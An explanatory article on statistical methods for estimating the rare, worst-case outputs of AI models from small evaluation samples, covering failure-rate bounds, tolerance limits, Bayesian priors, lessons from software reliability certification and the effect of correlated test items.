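# Estimating the extreme outputs of AI models from small random samples

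## What is being estimated, and from what kind of sample

Developers test an AI model before release by running it on a set of inputs and judging the outputs. According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a typical evaluation set has hundreds to thousands of queries, while language models in use receive billions a day. Estimating extreme outputs means using the small set to infer the worst, best or rarest outputs that the model will produce over the much larger number of queries. The methods come from ordinary sampling theory and from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes maxima and values above high thresholds.

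In a simple hypothetical case, an evaluator gives a model 1,000 prompts, samples one output for each, and finds no failures. The developer expects the model to receive 1,000,000 prompts once it is in use. The problem is to infer from the test how the model will behave on those 1,000,000 prompts.

A clean test of 1,000 prompts is evidence against high failure rates. If 1% of outputs were failures, and the evaluator had picked the prompts at random from the same source as the later million, the chance of a clean test would have been about 1 in 23,000. But a clean test does little to distinguish between low failure rates. At 1 failure in 10,000 outputs, the test comes out clean with probability 0.9999^1,000, or about 90%, and the later million prompts produce about 100 failures. At 1 in 10,000,000, it comes out clean 99.99% of the time, and the later million will most likely produce none. A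 larger test has the same problem at lower failure rates. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes a chat model that is likely to give in to a forbidden request on only one prompt in 100,000,000. A test of 1,000,000 prompts would most likely miss every such prompt, but about 100 of them would appear among ten billion prompts in use.

### Inputs, outputs and runs

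This arithmetic assumed random draws from a population, meaning the full set or distribution of inputs, outputs or runs that a claim is about. With language models, the draws happen at more than one level. One prompt arrives out of all those that might have, and the model then produces one of the outputs it might give to that prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) treat inputs and outputs as separate axes of safety evaluation, and object that existing tests cover many inputs but sample only one or a few outputs for each.

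Draws of outputs are the easier case. A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and one is picked at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often less probable tokens are picked; at temperature 0, or greedy decoding, the model always takes the most probable one. If an evaluator sends the same prompt again in a fresh session, at the same temperature above 0, the new output comes from the same distribution and nothing carries over from the previous one, so the draws are independent by construction. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) points out that this is unusual, since a person cannot completely forget an earlier attempt at a question and a doctor cannot undo a treatment to try it again.

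How much harmful behavior a single output misses depends on the model. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small open models, taking one greedy output and then 10,000 outputs at temperature 1 for each request. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful greedy output for 1.6% of the requests, and at least one harmful output among the 10,000 for 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B the shares were 0.3% and 17.9%. Some of the increase may be due to errors by the automated judge that labelled the outputs, because one false positive among 10,000 outputs is enough to add a request to the count.

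When the model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools, the natural unit is the whole run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents built on three open-weight models ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst run of the same agent. The spread persisted at temperature 0, where rounding in parallel computation and changes in the agent's environment still make runs diverge. Newer systems can vary less from run to run. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, includes five runs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same 50 tasks. The agent earned full credit on 42 tasks in all five runs, on two tasks in four runs, and on six tasks in none. Nearly all the variation was between tasks, so an evaluator would learn more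 from a new task than from a sixth run.

The total variance of a score equals the variance between inputs plus the average variance within one input. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works through a case where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12 and the average variance within them is 1/6, so repeating the same questions, however many times, removes at most two-thirds of the total. In the running example, ten outputs to each of the 1,000 prompts would not amount to 10,000 independent draws.

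Inputs cause more trouble than outputs because prompts are seldom chosen at random. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Only 17.1% used random sampling for any of their items and 7.0% used only random sampling, while 43.3% included items that the benchmark's makers had written by hand. Miller's formulas assume that the questions are random draws from a hypothetical, infinite and unseen "super-population". This has not been established for most benchmarks, though some claims don't require it. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which concerns the fixed questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which concerns the wider universe of similar questions. The clean test of 1,000 prompts shows only that those 1,000 outputs were clean. It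 is evidence about the other million only if there is some link between the evaluation set, the inputs tested beforehand, and the deployment set, the far more numerous inputs that the model receives in use.

A failure rate is defined only for a specified distribution of inputs. One way to specify that distribution is to draw test prompts from real traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, sampled user turns uniformly from recent ChatGPT conversations and had a new model write the next reply. The sample left out business accounts, traffic from other companies' software and conversations with attached files. Another way is to construct the distribution. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, generate prompts by a fixed random procedure based on the vocabulary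 of a second language model, and decode greedily so that only the prompt is random. They then estimate how often a response becomes extremely long or repetitive. Their estimates change substantially with the choice of second model, and they warn against reading them as frequencies in deployment.

### Mean, maximum and tail

Ten outputs with harm scores of 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 66 have a mean score (the sum divided by the count) of 10, although nine of them score below it. Their median, the value with half the scores on either side, is 3.5, and their maximum is 66. If the worst output had scored 166 instead, the mean would be 20 but the median would still be 3.5. A quantile is the value below which a stated fraction of the population lies, so the median is the 50% quantile. Among 1,000,000 outputs with distinct scores, 1,000 lie above the 99.9% quantile. The tail of a distribution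 contains its rarest, most extreme values, such as those 1,000.

Draws are independent when the result of one leaves the probabilities for the others unchanged. At a failure rate of 1%, two independent draws both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. Exchangeability is a weaker condition, which requires only that the joint probability of a set of results stay the same when the results are reordered. Suppose two prompts in a list of ten cause failures, and an evaluator picks two prompts without putting the first back. The order "fail, pass" has probability 2/10 × 8/9 and the order "pass, fail" has probability 8/10 × 2/9, which are equal. The draws are therefore exchangeable, but they are not independent, because a failure on the first pick lowers the chance of one on the second from 2/10 to 1/9. Independent draws from a single distribution are always exchangeable. Exchangeability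 is easier to meet than independence because an evaluator can also get it by shuffling a fixed list.

As a sample grows, its mean settles near the population mean, but its maximum can keep rising. For example, a risk score, a continuous measure of how close an input brings the model to failure, might exceed 1 for one input in 10, 2 for one in 100, 3 for one in 1,000, and so on. The population mean would be about 0.43. The mean of 1,000 draws would typically fall within about 0.014 of it, and the mean of 1,000,000 draws within about 0.0004. Over the same range, the largest score would typically rise from a little above 3 to a little above 6. Each draw has a weight of only 1/n in the mean, and high and low values offset each other. A new draw can raise the maximum but never lower it, and a thousand times as many draws reach values a thousand times as rare.

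The shape of the tail determines how fast the highest score rises as the sample grows. The highest throw of a die usually reaches its limit of 6 within a dozen or so throws, while some heavy-tailed populations contain single values so large that even the sample mean does not converge. Because the highest of n scores is random, Schwarzer and Niekum instead forecast a fixed quantity near it, Q(n), the score that one task in n exceeds. A task may be a prompt or the layout of an agent's environment. In the earlier example, Q(1,000) is 3 and Q(1,000,000) is 6.

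### Three measures of risk in deployment

The running example has no such score. Each output is either a failure or not, so if none of 1,000 outputs is a failure, the maximum is zero. Jones and colleagues instead use a continuous measure they call the elicitation probability, which is the probability that one sampled output to a given input shows the behaviour being studied. If 3 of 1,000 outputs to a prompt contain working instructions for making chlorine gas, the estimate for that prompt is 0.003.

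From the elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ of n deployment inputs they derive the worst-query risk, which is simply the largest of them. The behaviour frequency is the share of inputs in the population whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, say 0.5; it measures how common the inputs are that bring out the behaviour routinely. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad output when the model answers each of the n inputs once:

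aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Three invented models, each facing the 1,000,000 prompts of the running example, show how far these quantities can come apart.

| Elicitation probabilities | Worst-query risk | Share of prompts above 0.5 | Expected bad outputs | Aggregate risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 on every prompt | 0.00001 | 0 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 0.9 on a single prompt, 0 on the rest | 0.9 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.9 | 90% |
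| 1 in 100,000,000 on every prompt | 0.00000001 | 0 | 0.01 | 1% |

For the model in the top row, an evaluator could sample 1,000 outputs from any one prompt and find no failure 99 times in 100, yet a failure somewhere in the deployment is almost certain. Jones and colleagues found the same pattern with real models, whose aggregate risk could be high even when no single query had a high elicitation probability. For all three models in the table, the evaluator's test of 1,000 random prompts would find no failures at least 99% of the time.

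When the risk is spread evenly over many prompts, the expected number of bad outputs is close to the aggregate risk (the chance of at least one bad output) only while both are small. Angell and colleagues consider 1,000,000 queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm. The average is one harmful output a day, but the chance of at least one on a given day is 63%.

Aggregate risk is the relevant quantity if a single bad output would be a catastrophe. Worst-query risk matters more if an attacker can find a prompt that works and share it, because others will then reuse it. A low elicitation probability gives little protection against repeated attempts. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary of the work by Jones and colleagues, gives the example of a jailbreak (a technique for getting round a model's refusals) that fails in thousands of test attempts but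 works after a million in deployment. With strictly deterministic decoding, the two risks are no longer distinct, because every elicitation probability is 0 or 1 and a single prompt that produces the bad output raises both risks to 1.

If an evaluator samples one output per prompt, as in the running example, and the prompts are random draws, the failure count estimates the mean elicitation probability in the population. That mean is enough to determine the chance of at least one failure in a fresh random deployment set of known size. But the failure count doesn't show how the risk is divided among prompts. A mean of 1 in 100,000 could arise because every prompt has that probability of failing, or because one prompt in 100,000 fails every time. To tell these cases apart, the evaluator has to sample the same prompts repeatedly or read the probabilities of particular outputs directly from the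 model. Jones and colleagues did both, and extrapolated from the highest values they found.

These definitions also apply to behaviour that isn't harmful. If the behaviour is a correct solution and the n inputs are k attempts at one task, the formula for aggregate risk gives pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. One of the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested had an average success rate across the tasks of 34.4% with one attempt and 52.9% with five. A developer who keeps the best of many attempts and an evaluator who looks for the most dangerous reply are both interested in the top of the distribution of results.

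## What random sampling alone guarantees about the median, the quantiles and the maximum

Random draws support some statements about a population even when the evaluator knows nothing about the shape of its distribution. An independent draw falls below the q-quantile with probability q, whatever the values in the population are, so the number of draws below it has the same distribution as the number of heads in repeated tosses of a weighted coin. This requires the draws to be independent and to come from the population being studied. Correlated draws give less information than the same number of independent ones, and draws from a different population support statements only about that population.

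### The median

A single draw falls above the median with probability 1/2. All n draws fall above it with probability (1/2)^n, and all n fall below it with the same probability. In every other case the smallest draw is below the median and the largest is above it. The probability that the sample's range contains the median is therefore

1 − 2 × (1/2)^n = 1 − (1/2)^(n−1)

This gives 50% for two draws, 75% for three and 93.75% for five. The five-draw case is the "rule of five" in Douglas Hubbard's book *How to Measure Anything*, which Itana (2019) summarised in a book-club report. The formula does not depend on population size, so five random outputs bracket the median length of a billion outputs about as reliably as that of a thousand. If several outputs share the median length, the probability can only be higher.

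The percentage describes how the procedure performs over many samples. About 15 of every 16 samples of five have a range that contains the median, but an evaluator with a single sample cannot tell whether its range does.

The range can also be too wide to be useful. Suppose the ten harm scores from the earlier example (1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 66) were a random sample. Their range contains the population median with a probability of at least 99.8%, but it runs from 1 to 66. Dropping the lowest and highest scores leaves an interval from 2 to 8, which still contains the median with a probability of at least 97.9%. Skeptric's *94% confidence with 5 measurements* tabulates the sample sizes needed for narrower intervals. For 90% confidence, an evaluator needs 5 draws to use the smallest and largest values, 8 to use the second value from each end, and 11 to use the third.

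A sample value identified by its rank, such as the second smallest or the largest, is an order statistic. The interval from the kth smallest to the kth largest value misses the median only if fewer than k draws fall on one side of it. Counting the coin-toss sequences in which this happens gives

coverage = 1 − 2 × [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,k−1)] / 2^n

where C(n,j) is the number of ways to choose j draws out of n. With 100 draws, the 40th and 61st smallest values enclose the median with a probability of about 96.5%. With 1,000 draws, the 469th and 532nd do so with about 95.4%, and only some 6% of the sample lies between them. Even this interval can be wide if the population has few values near its middle, for example when half of a model's outputs are short refusals and the other half are long answers.

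### Other quantiles

The largest of n draws lies below the q-quantile only if every draw does, which happens with probability q^n. The largest draw therefore exceeds the q-quantile with probability 1 − q^n. This probability is at least 95% when n is at least log 0.05 / log q.

| Quantile | Share of the population above it | Draws needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 299 |
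| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 99.9999% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 |

The statistician S. S. Wilks introduced this use of ranked values in 1941. It gives a tolerance limit, a value that lies above at least a stated share of the population with a stated confidence. If the longest of 59 random outputs has 4,000 tokens, an evaluator can be 95% confident that at least 95% of the model's outputs are no longer than that.

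The highest of 1,000 draws exceeds the 99.7% quantile with 95% confidence. It has a 63% chance of exceeding the 99.9% quantile and a 0.1% chance of exceeding the 99.9999% quantile. The evaluator in the running example would need a test about three times the size of the deployment to exceed the 99.9999% quantile with 95% confidence.

Lower-ranked values can serve as limits too. The rth largest draw exceeds the q-quantile whenever at least r draws do, and the binomial formula gives the probability. Among 1,000 draws, the fifth largest exceeds the 99% quantile with a probability of 97.1%, and the sixth largest with 93.4%. An evaluator who wants at least 95% confidence has to use the fifth, which gives more confidence than necessary. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) criticises Wilks's method because ranks are whole numbers, which often makes the limits more extreme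 than they need to be, especially in small and moderate samples.

*Sampling strategy and statistical analysis for radioactive waste characterization* (Pérot, Le Cocguen and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to 2,714 drums of nuclear waste that give off hydrogen. Measuring one drum took more than a month. The team chose a sample of 38, the size at which the second-highest value exceeds the 90% quantile with 90% confidence. Using the highest value instead would have required only 22 drums. The resulting limit was 8.3 litres a year, under the target of 10. The highest drum in the sample gave off 13.97, which is consistent with the limit because a limit for 90% of the drums allows up to 271 to exceed it. The stated confidence is only approximate, since 15 of the drums already had measurements and the team redrew any sample that did not resemble the population on four characteristics.

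Pérot and colleagues also fitted a normal distribution to the logarithms of the measurements, which put the 95% quantile at 8.5 litres. A statistical test rejected the fit, and they expected the figure to be hard to defend to safety authorities. Wilks's limit needs no such fit. According to *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems*, Herbert Robbins proved that only order statistics can give tolerance limits that hold for every distribution. But Wilks's limit discards information, and an analyst who knows the distribution's shape can get an equally narrow interval from fewer draws.

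Reactor engineers use the same method on computer simulations. They vary the inputs at random, run the simulation 59 times and take the highest result as a limit for 95% of cases. Pál and Makai, in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, objected that repeating the exercise gives a higher limit with non-negligible probability. By symmetry, that probability is one half for two samples of equal size. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) adds that the two maxima can differ considerably. It proposes fixing a limit in advance, counting the results that cross it, and using a variant of the Clopper–Pearson method to bound the proportion of all cases that would cross it. The objection doesn't invalidate the guarantee about 95% of cases, but it does apply to an evaluator who reports the highest observed score as if it were a property of the model.

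### The maximum

Suppose now that every output in the running example has a risk score, that no two scores tie, and that the 1,000 test outputs and the 1,000,000 later ones are exchangeable. Each of the 1,001,000 outputs is then equally likely to have the highest score. With m tested outputs and n future ones, the highest score falls in the tested part with probability

m / (m + n) = 1,000 / 1,001,000 ≈ 0.1%

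Before looking at a single score, the evaluator can be 99.9% sure that the worst output will appear only after release.

The formula also shows how long a test maximum is likely to remain the highest score. In *Recurrence of Extreme Observations* (1958), Wilks studied how many further draws it takes to beat the largest of m. The chance that n further draws produce no higher value is m/(m + n), which is 95% for n = m/19, one half for n = m, and 5% for n = 19m. After a test of 1,000 prompts, the highest score has a 95% chance of remaining the highest through only 52 further prompts and a 5% chance through 19,000. The mean number of draws needed to beat it is infinite, because a sample occasionally contains a value so high that almost nothing in the population exceeds it. The mean number needed to beat the second-highest value is m.

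A later output beats all 1,000 test outputs with probability 1/1,001, so about 999 of the 1,000,000 later outputs should do so on average. *Breaking Records and Breaking Boards* (Glick, 1978) applies the same symmetry to draws in sequence. The kth draw sets a new record with probability 1/k, so the expected number of records in n draws is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is 7.49 for 1,000 draws and 14.39 for 1,000,000. The evaluator can therefore expect about seven records during the test and about seven more in use, even though the deployment is a thousand times larger.

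Real data can follow this pattern closely. Glick counted record highs and lows in 65 years of monthly rainfall in Vancouver, reading each series forwards and then backwards. The average was 4.77 records per series, against an expected 4.76. Athletic records fall far more often than records in a random sequence, because training and recruitment have improved. A random sequence of 100 draws has less than a 5% chance of producing ten or more record highs. A long run of new highs in a deployment log would therefore suggest that later prompts are not exchangeable with earlier ones, perhaps because users have learned to write more effective attacks.

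None of these results limits how high the maximum can be. Suppose two sets of 1,000,000 outputs are identical except for one output, which scores 1 in the first set and 1,000 in the second. A random sample of 1,000 has a 99.9% chance of missing that output. If it does, the evaluator has the same data for both sets, so any rule for computing an upper limit from the data gives the same limit for both. A limit below 1,000 is wrong for the second set, and a limit of 1,000 or more is wrong for a third set in which that output scores above the limit.

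A rule that always gives a finite upper limit on the maximum can be right at least 95% of the time for every possible set of outputs only if the sample includes the odd output at least 95% of the time. That requires sampling 950,000 of the 1,000,000 outputs, and certainty requires sampling all of them. Some scores have a ceiling by definition, such as a probability, which can't exceed 1, but that ceiling is known without sampling. Hoeffding's inequality limits the error in a sample's mean, and the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits the error in its whole distribution curve, but neither limits how far the maximum can be above the largest observation.

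### A test with no failures

Outputs in the original running example only pass or fail, so all 1,000 results tie and their ranks carry no information. The evaluator can still set an upper limit on the failure rate. If each output fails with probability p, a test of n outputs comes out clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which a clean test would have had only a 5% chance:

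(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the rule of three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. *Rules of Three and Five* (Jose, 2017) introduces the rule with an example of 30 pass-or-fail tests and no failures. The approximation gives an upper bound of 10% on the failure rate, and the exact formula gives 9.5%.

If 1,000 random outputs contain no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3%, or about 3,000 failures in 1,000,000 prompts. A model with a higher rate would have passed this test less than one time in 20. The limit is not an estimate of the failure rate, which could be much lower or even zero, and it doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.3%. At 99% confidence, the limit is 4.6 rather than 3 divided by the number of outputs, which allows about 4,600 failures. A single failure among the 1,000 outputs would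 raise the 95% limit to about 0.47%.

This is Wilks's calculation again, with failures as the part of the population above the 99.7% quantile. Exchangeability alone gives nearly the same number. Suppose the 1,001,000 outputs of the test and deployment together include K failures. Each failure has about a 0.1% chance of landing in the test, so the chance that none do is about 0.999^K. This falls to 5% when K is about 3,000, or about 0.3% of the outputs.

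Stronger claims need far larger tests. To claim at most one expected failure in the deployment, the evaluator needs about 3 million clean outputs. For a 95% chance of no failures in the deployment, the failure rate must be below about 5 in 100 million, and showing that with 95% confidence takes about 58 million clean outputs.

### Adding prior beliefs

A confidence limit gives no probability that the next million outputs will be free of failures. Bayesian statistics does give one, but it needs a prior, a probability distribution over the failure rate that represents the evaluator's beliefs before the test. Under a uniform prior, every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After m clean outputs, the probability density of a rate p is proportional to (1 − p)^m. Averaging the chance of n more clean outputs, (1 − p)^n, over that density gives

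probability of no failure in the next n = (m + 1) / (m + n + 1)

In the running example this is 1,001/1,001,001, or 0.1%. The result nearly matches m/(m + n) because a uniform prior is equivalent to treating the boundary between pass and failure as one more random draw from the population of scores.

A uniform prior puts the average failure rate at 50% and the chance that the rate is below one in a million at one in a million. Few evaluators believe this about a finished product. Other priors lead to very different answers from the same clean test, as these invented cases show.

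| Belief before the test | Chance of no failure in 1,000,000 outputs, before the test | The same chance after 1,000 clean outputs |
|---|---|---|
| All rates equally likely | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| 1% chance that the rate is zero, otherwise all rates equally likely | 1% | 91% |
| 50% chance that the rate is zero, otherwise all rates equally likely | 50% | 99.9% |
| 50% chance that the rate is zero, otherwise 1 in 100,000 | 50% | 50.3% |

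The clean test is very informative for an evaluator who thought the model either never had the failure or had it often, but almost uninformative for one who feared a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, because a model with that rate would almost always pass.

### Certifying very low failure rates

Two 1993 papers applied this to software that controls aircraft, reactors and trains. A common requirement in civil aviation was fewer than one catastrophic failure in 10^9 hours of operation. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli modelled a program that fails with the same small probability on every input. If its probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be at most 10^−9, its mean time to failure has to be about 10^10 hours. Testing one copy would take about 1.14 million years on average to produce a failure, and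 testing 10,000 copies at once would take about 114 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion using a Bayesian argument. For an observer who starts with no useful prior knowledge, the chance that a program will run for another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and it would need to run for 10^9 hours without failure to have an even chance of running for another 10^9.

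They then asked what an observer must believe beforehand to give a program an even chance of lasting 1,000,000 hours after watching it run for only 1,000 hours without failing. In the two cases they worked out, the observer already gave it a 46% and a 49.9% chance before the test. Their conclusion that such an observer must already believe the claim is somewhat too strong. Their prior has two adjustable numbers, a and b, and with a = 0.1003 and b = 1 the test raises the observer's estimate from 25% to 50%. That observer spreads belief over failure rates many orders of magnitude apart, so the test eliminates a large part of it. But 25% is still a substantial belief that the program is extremely reliable, and it must come from something other than the test.

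The difficulty remains even if each failure is repaired as it appears. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total running time grew nearly 12-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. Frequent faults show up early. The remaining ones are harder to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so failure-free tests from before the repair are weaker evidence about the repaired system.

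Faster testing helps in some cases. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a month and a tester can check each input in a tenth of a second, testing to even the aviation target takes only 16 days. They set this case aside because flight-control software receives ten or more inputs a second. A developer can run many copies of a language model in parallel, which makes a test of 3,000,000 outputs feasible, but the outputs must then be judged. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, argued that once long simulated tests of any system are easy to run, the main doubt is whether the means of judging the results can be trusted. An automated judge that wrongly flags one output in 10,000 would raise 300 false alarms in a test of 3,000,000. If the judge cannot detect some type of failure, a larger test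 gives no further protection against that type.

Observed behaviour cannot support the claim alone, so its defenders appeal to prior evidence, such as the record of earlier products from the same developer or method. Some complex systems have excellent records. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly kept downtime within three minutes a year until a large outage in January 1990. But under a uniform prior, n successes in n projects give a probability of only (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next project will succeed. Ten successes in ten projects give 92%, on the optimistic assumption that the new product resembles the old ones.

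Mathematical proof is another source of prior evidence. A proof can contain errors, and even a correct one applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may be inaccurate. Littlewood and Strigini expected a good record and a long clean test together to justify more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

In 2011 they clarified the role of prior evidence. Careful design and proof aim to remove every fault, so they are evidence that a program is perfect, rather than that its failure rate is below some figure above zero. As the table of priors shows, even a modest initial probability of perfection can make a clean test persuasive if the alternatives are mostly high failure rates. They also said that the limit on what testing can establish depends on the system and the evidence available about it, and denied having set the universal limit of 10^−4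 or 10^−5 failures per demand that others had often attributed to them. Arguing for perfection is hard for a language model that samples its outputs, because the model gives some probability to nearly every text. A claim that it never produces a certain output would have to rest on something outside the model, such as a filter.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability that way is difficult. The aviation guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini quote set no numerical target for software errors. Under British nuclear guidelines, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands. Plant designers who need a lower overall risk have to add separate safety mechanisms.

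Separate mechanisms multiply the protection only if they do not tend to fail on the same inputs. In experiments where different teams wrote versions of the same program, combining the versions improved reliability much less than independent failures would imply, partly because some inputs are hard for every version. The same problem arises with a filter on a language model. Suppose the filter catches all of 1,000 failures drawn at random from those the model produces. By the rule of three, the filter misses at most 0.3% of failures and the model fails on at most 0.3% of prompts, so at most about 9 outputs in a million would be failures that the filter misses. Each 0.3% limit has its own 5% chance of being wrong. The evaluator in the running example cannot test the filter this way, because the 1,000 clean outputs include no failures, and handwritten failures may be easier to catch than the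 model's own.

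## Samples whose draws are correlated

The 0.3% limit on the failure rate in the running example depends on the 1,000 draws being independent. Suppose the evaluator instead wrote the prompts by filling in 20 templates, each with 50 different sets of details. Prompts from the same template would tend to pass or fail together, so the test would provide less information about the failure rate than 1,000 independent draws would.

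Many benchmarks contain groups of related items. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), a test of whether AI agents break European law, expands 60 original requests into 600. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and MGSM has the same 250 arithmetic problems in ten languages. All 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 software repositories. Paraphrases of one request, repeated outputs to one prompt and agent runs in one environment are also correlated, because the draws in each group share something that influences the result.

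### Outputs to the same prompt

Fresh outputs to the same randomly chosen prompt are correlated, even though they are independent given the prompt. Suppose the chance of failure, p, is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts, like the chance of a correct answer in Miller's example. Two outputs to two different random prompts both fail with probability 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/4. Two outputs to the same random prompt both fail with probability 1/3, the average of p² over all prompts. The probability is higher because a failure on the first output is evidence that p is high for that prompt.

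A cluster is a group of draws with something in common. The within-cluster correlation, ρ, measures how strongly results in the same cluster are correlated, and equals the variance between clusters divided by the total variance. If ρ is 0, sharing a cluster makes no difference, and if it is 1, all draws in a cluster have the same result. Miller's variances of 1/12 between questions and 1/6 within them give a ρ of 1/3.

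Whether the correlation matters depends on what the evaluator is estimating. An evaluator who samples 1,000 outputs to one prompt has 1,000 independent draws for estimating that prompt's elicitation probability, but only one draw from the population of prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts drew a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. These counts are enough to estimate the failure rate per prompt. The rate per response, which matters more to users, is unknown because Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

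### The design effect

Suppose each draw has variance σ², and any two draws from the same cluster have correlation ρ. The sum of m draws from one cluster has m variance terms of σ² each and m(m − 1) covariance terms of ρσ² each. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the cluster's mean:

σ²/m × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Averaging over k independent clusters of this size divides the variance by k. With n = km draws in total, the variance of the sample mean is therefore σ²/n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ], compared with σ²/n for n independent draws. The factor in brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of draws by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent draws that would estimate the mean equally well:

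effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If ρ is 0.3, the 1,000 prompts from 20 templates of 50 have a design effect of 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7 and an effective sample size of about 64. Writing more prompts from the same templates barely increases the effective sample size. With 500 prompts per template, the total would rise to 10,000 but the effective sample size would be only 66. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) explains this by deriving that a single cluster is never worth more than 1/ρ independent draws, however many draws it contains. Using 100 templates of ten instead would give the original 1,000 prompts an effective sample size of 270.

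Measured correlations vary widely. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small mathematics model on problems generated from templates, averaging 16 answers per problem, and analysed 129 public sets of results on SWE-bench Verified. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) reports results for 30 models on industrial maintenance questions generated from rules. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran agents 64 times on each question in GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use.

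| Draws from one cluster | Source | ρ | Independent draws that ten are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems from one template | Qiu | 0.74 | 1.3 |
| Programming tasks from one repository | Qiu | 0.034 (median) | 7.7 |
| Maintenance questions from one rule | *DiagnosticIQ* | 0.90 (mean) | 1.1 |
| Agent runs on one question | Mustahsan and colleagues | 0.30 to 0.77 | 1.3 to 2.7 |

Repeated ratings from an automated judge are also correlated. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of the same answer by one model carried as much information as between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. Repeating a rating with the same model therefore removes little of its error.

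The correlation depends on the model as well as the benchmark. Across the SWE-bench results, the middle 90% of correlations ranged from 0.007 to 0.073. The formula also assumes an unlimited supply of clusters. When Qiu drew 100 mathematics problems from 10 templates rather than 100, the standard deviation of the score rose from 2.7 to 9.2 percentage points. In a check on held-out problems, the simple formula predicted a 2.77-fold increase, but the measured increase was 3.52-fold. Most of the gap arose because drawing 100 templates used a large share of those available, which made the scores unusually stable. A version of the formula that accounted for this predicted a 3.49-fold increase.

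For a fixed number of runs, an evaluator estimates the mean most precisely by covering as many clusters as possible. In an example from Mustahsan and colleagues, the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them, and four runs on each of 100 tasks give a standard error 68% lower than 40 runs on each of ten tasks.

### Clustered standard errors

The standard error of a score measures how much the score would vary over repeated samples. The usual formula treats the draws as independent. A clustered standard error adds a term for each pair of draws in the same cluster:

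(clustered SE)² = (usual SE)² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here s̄ is the mean score, and the sum counts every pair in both orders. If draws from the same cluster tend to fall on the same side of the mean, the products are mostly positive and the standard error rises. The evaluator doesn't need to estimate ρ separately.

Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) recommends clustering on the unit of randomisation, such as the passage in a reading test, and reports that clustered standard errors on popular tests can be over three times as large as the usual ones. For Anthropic models, Miller gives ratios of 3.05 on DROP, 1.88 on MGSM and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. The variance of a mean is inversely proportional to sample size, so tripling the standard error divides the effective sample size for the mean by nine. At a ratio of 3.05, DROP's 9,622 questions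 estimated the mean about as precisely as 1,030 independent questions would.

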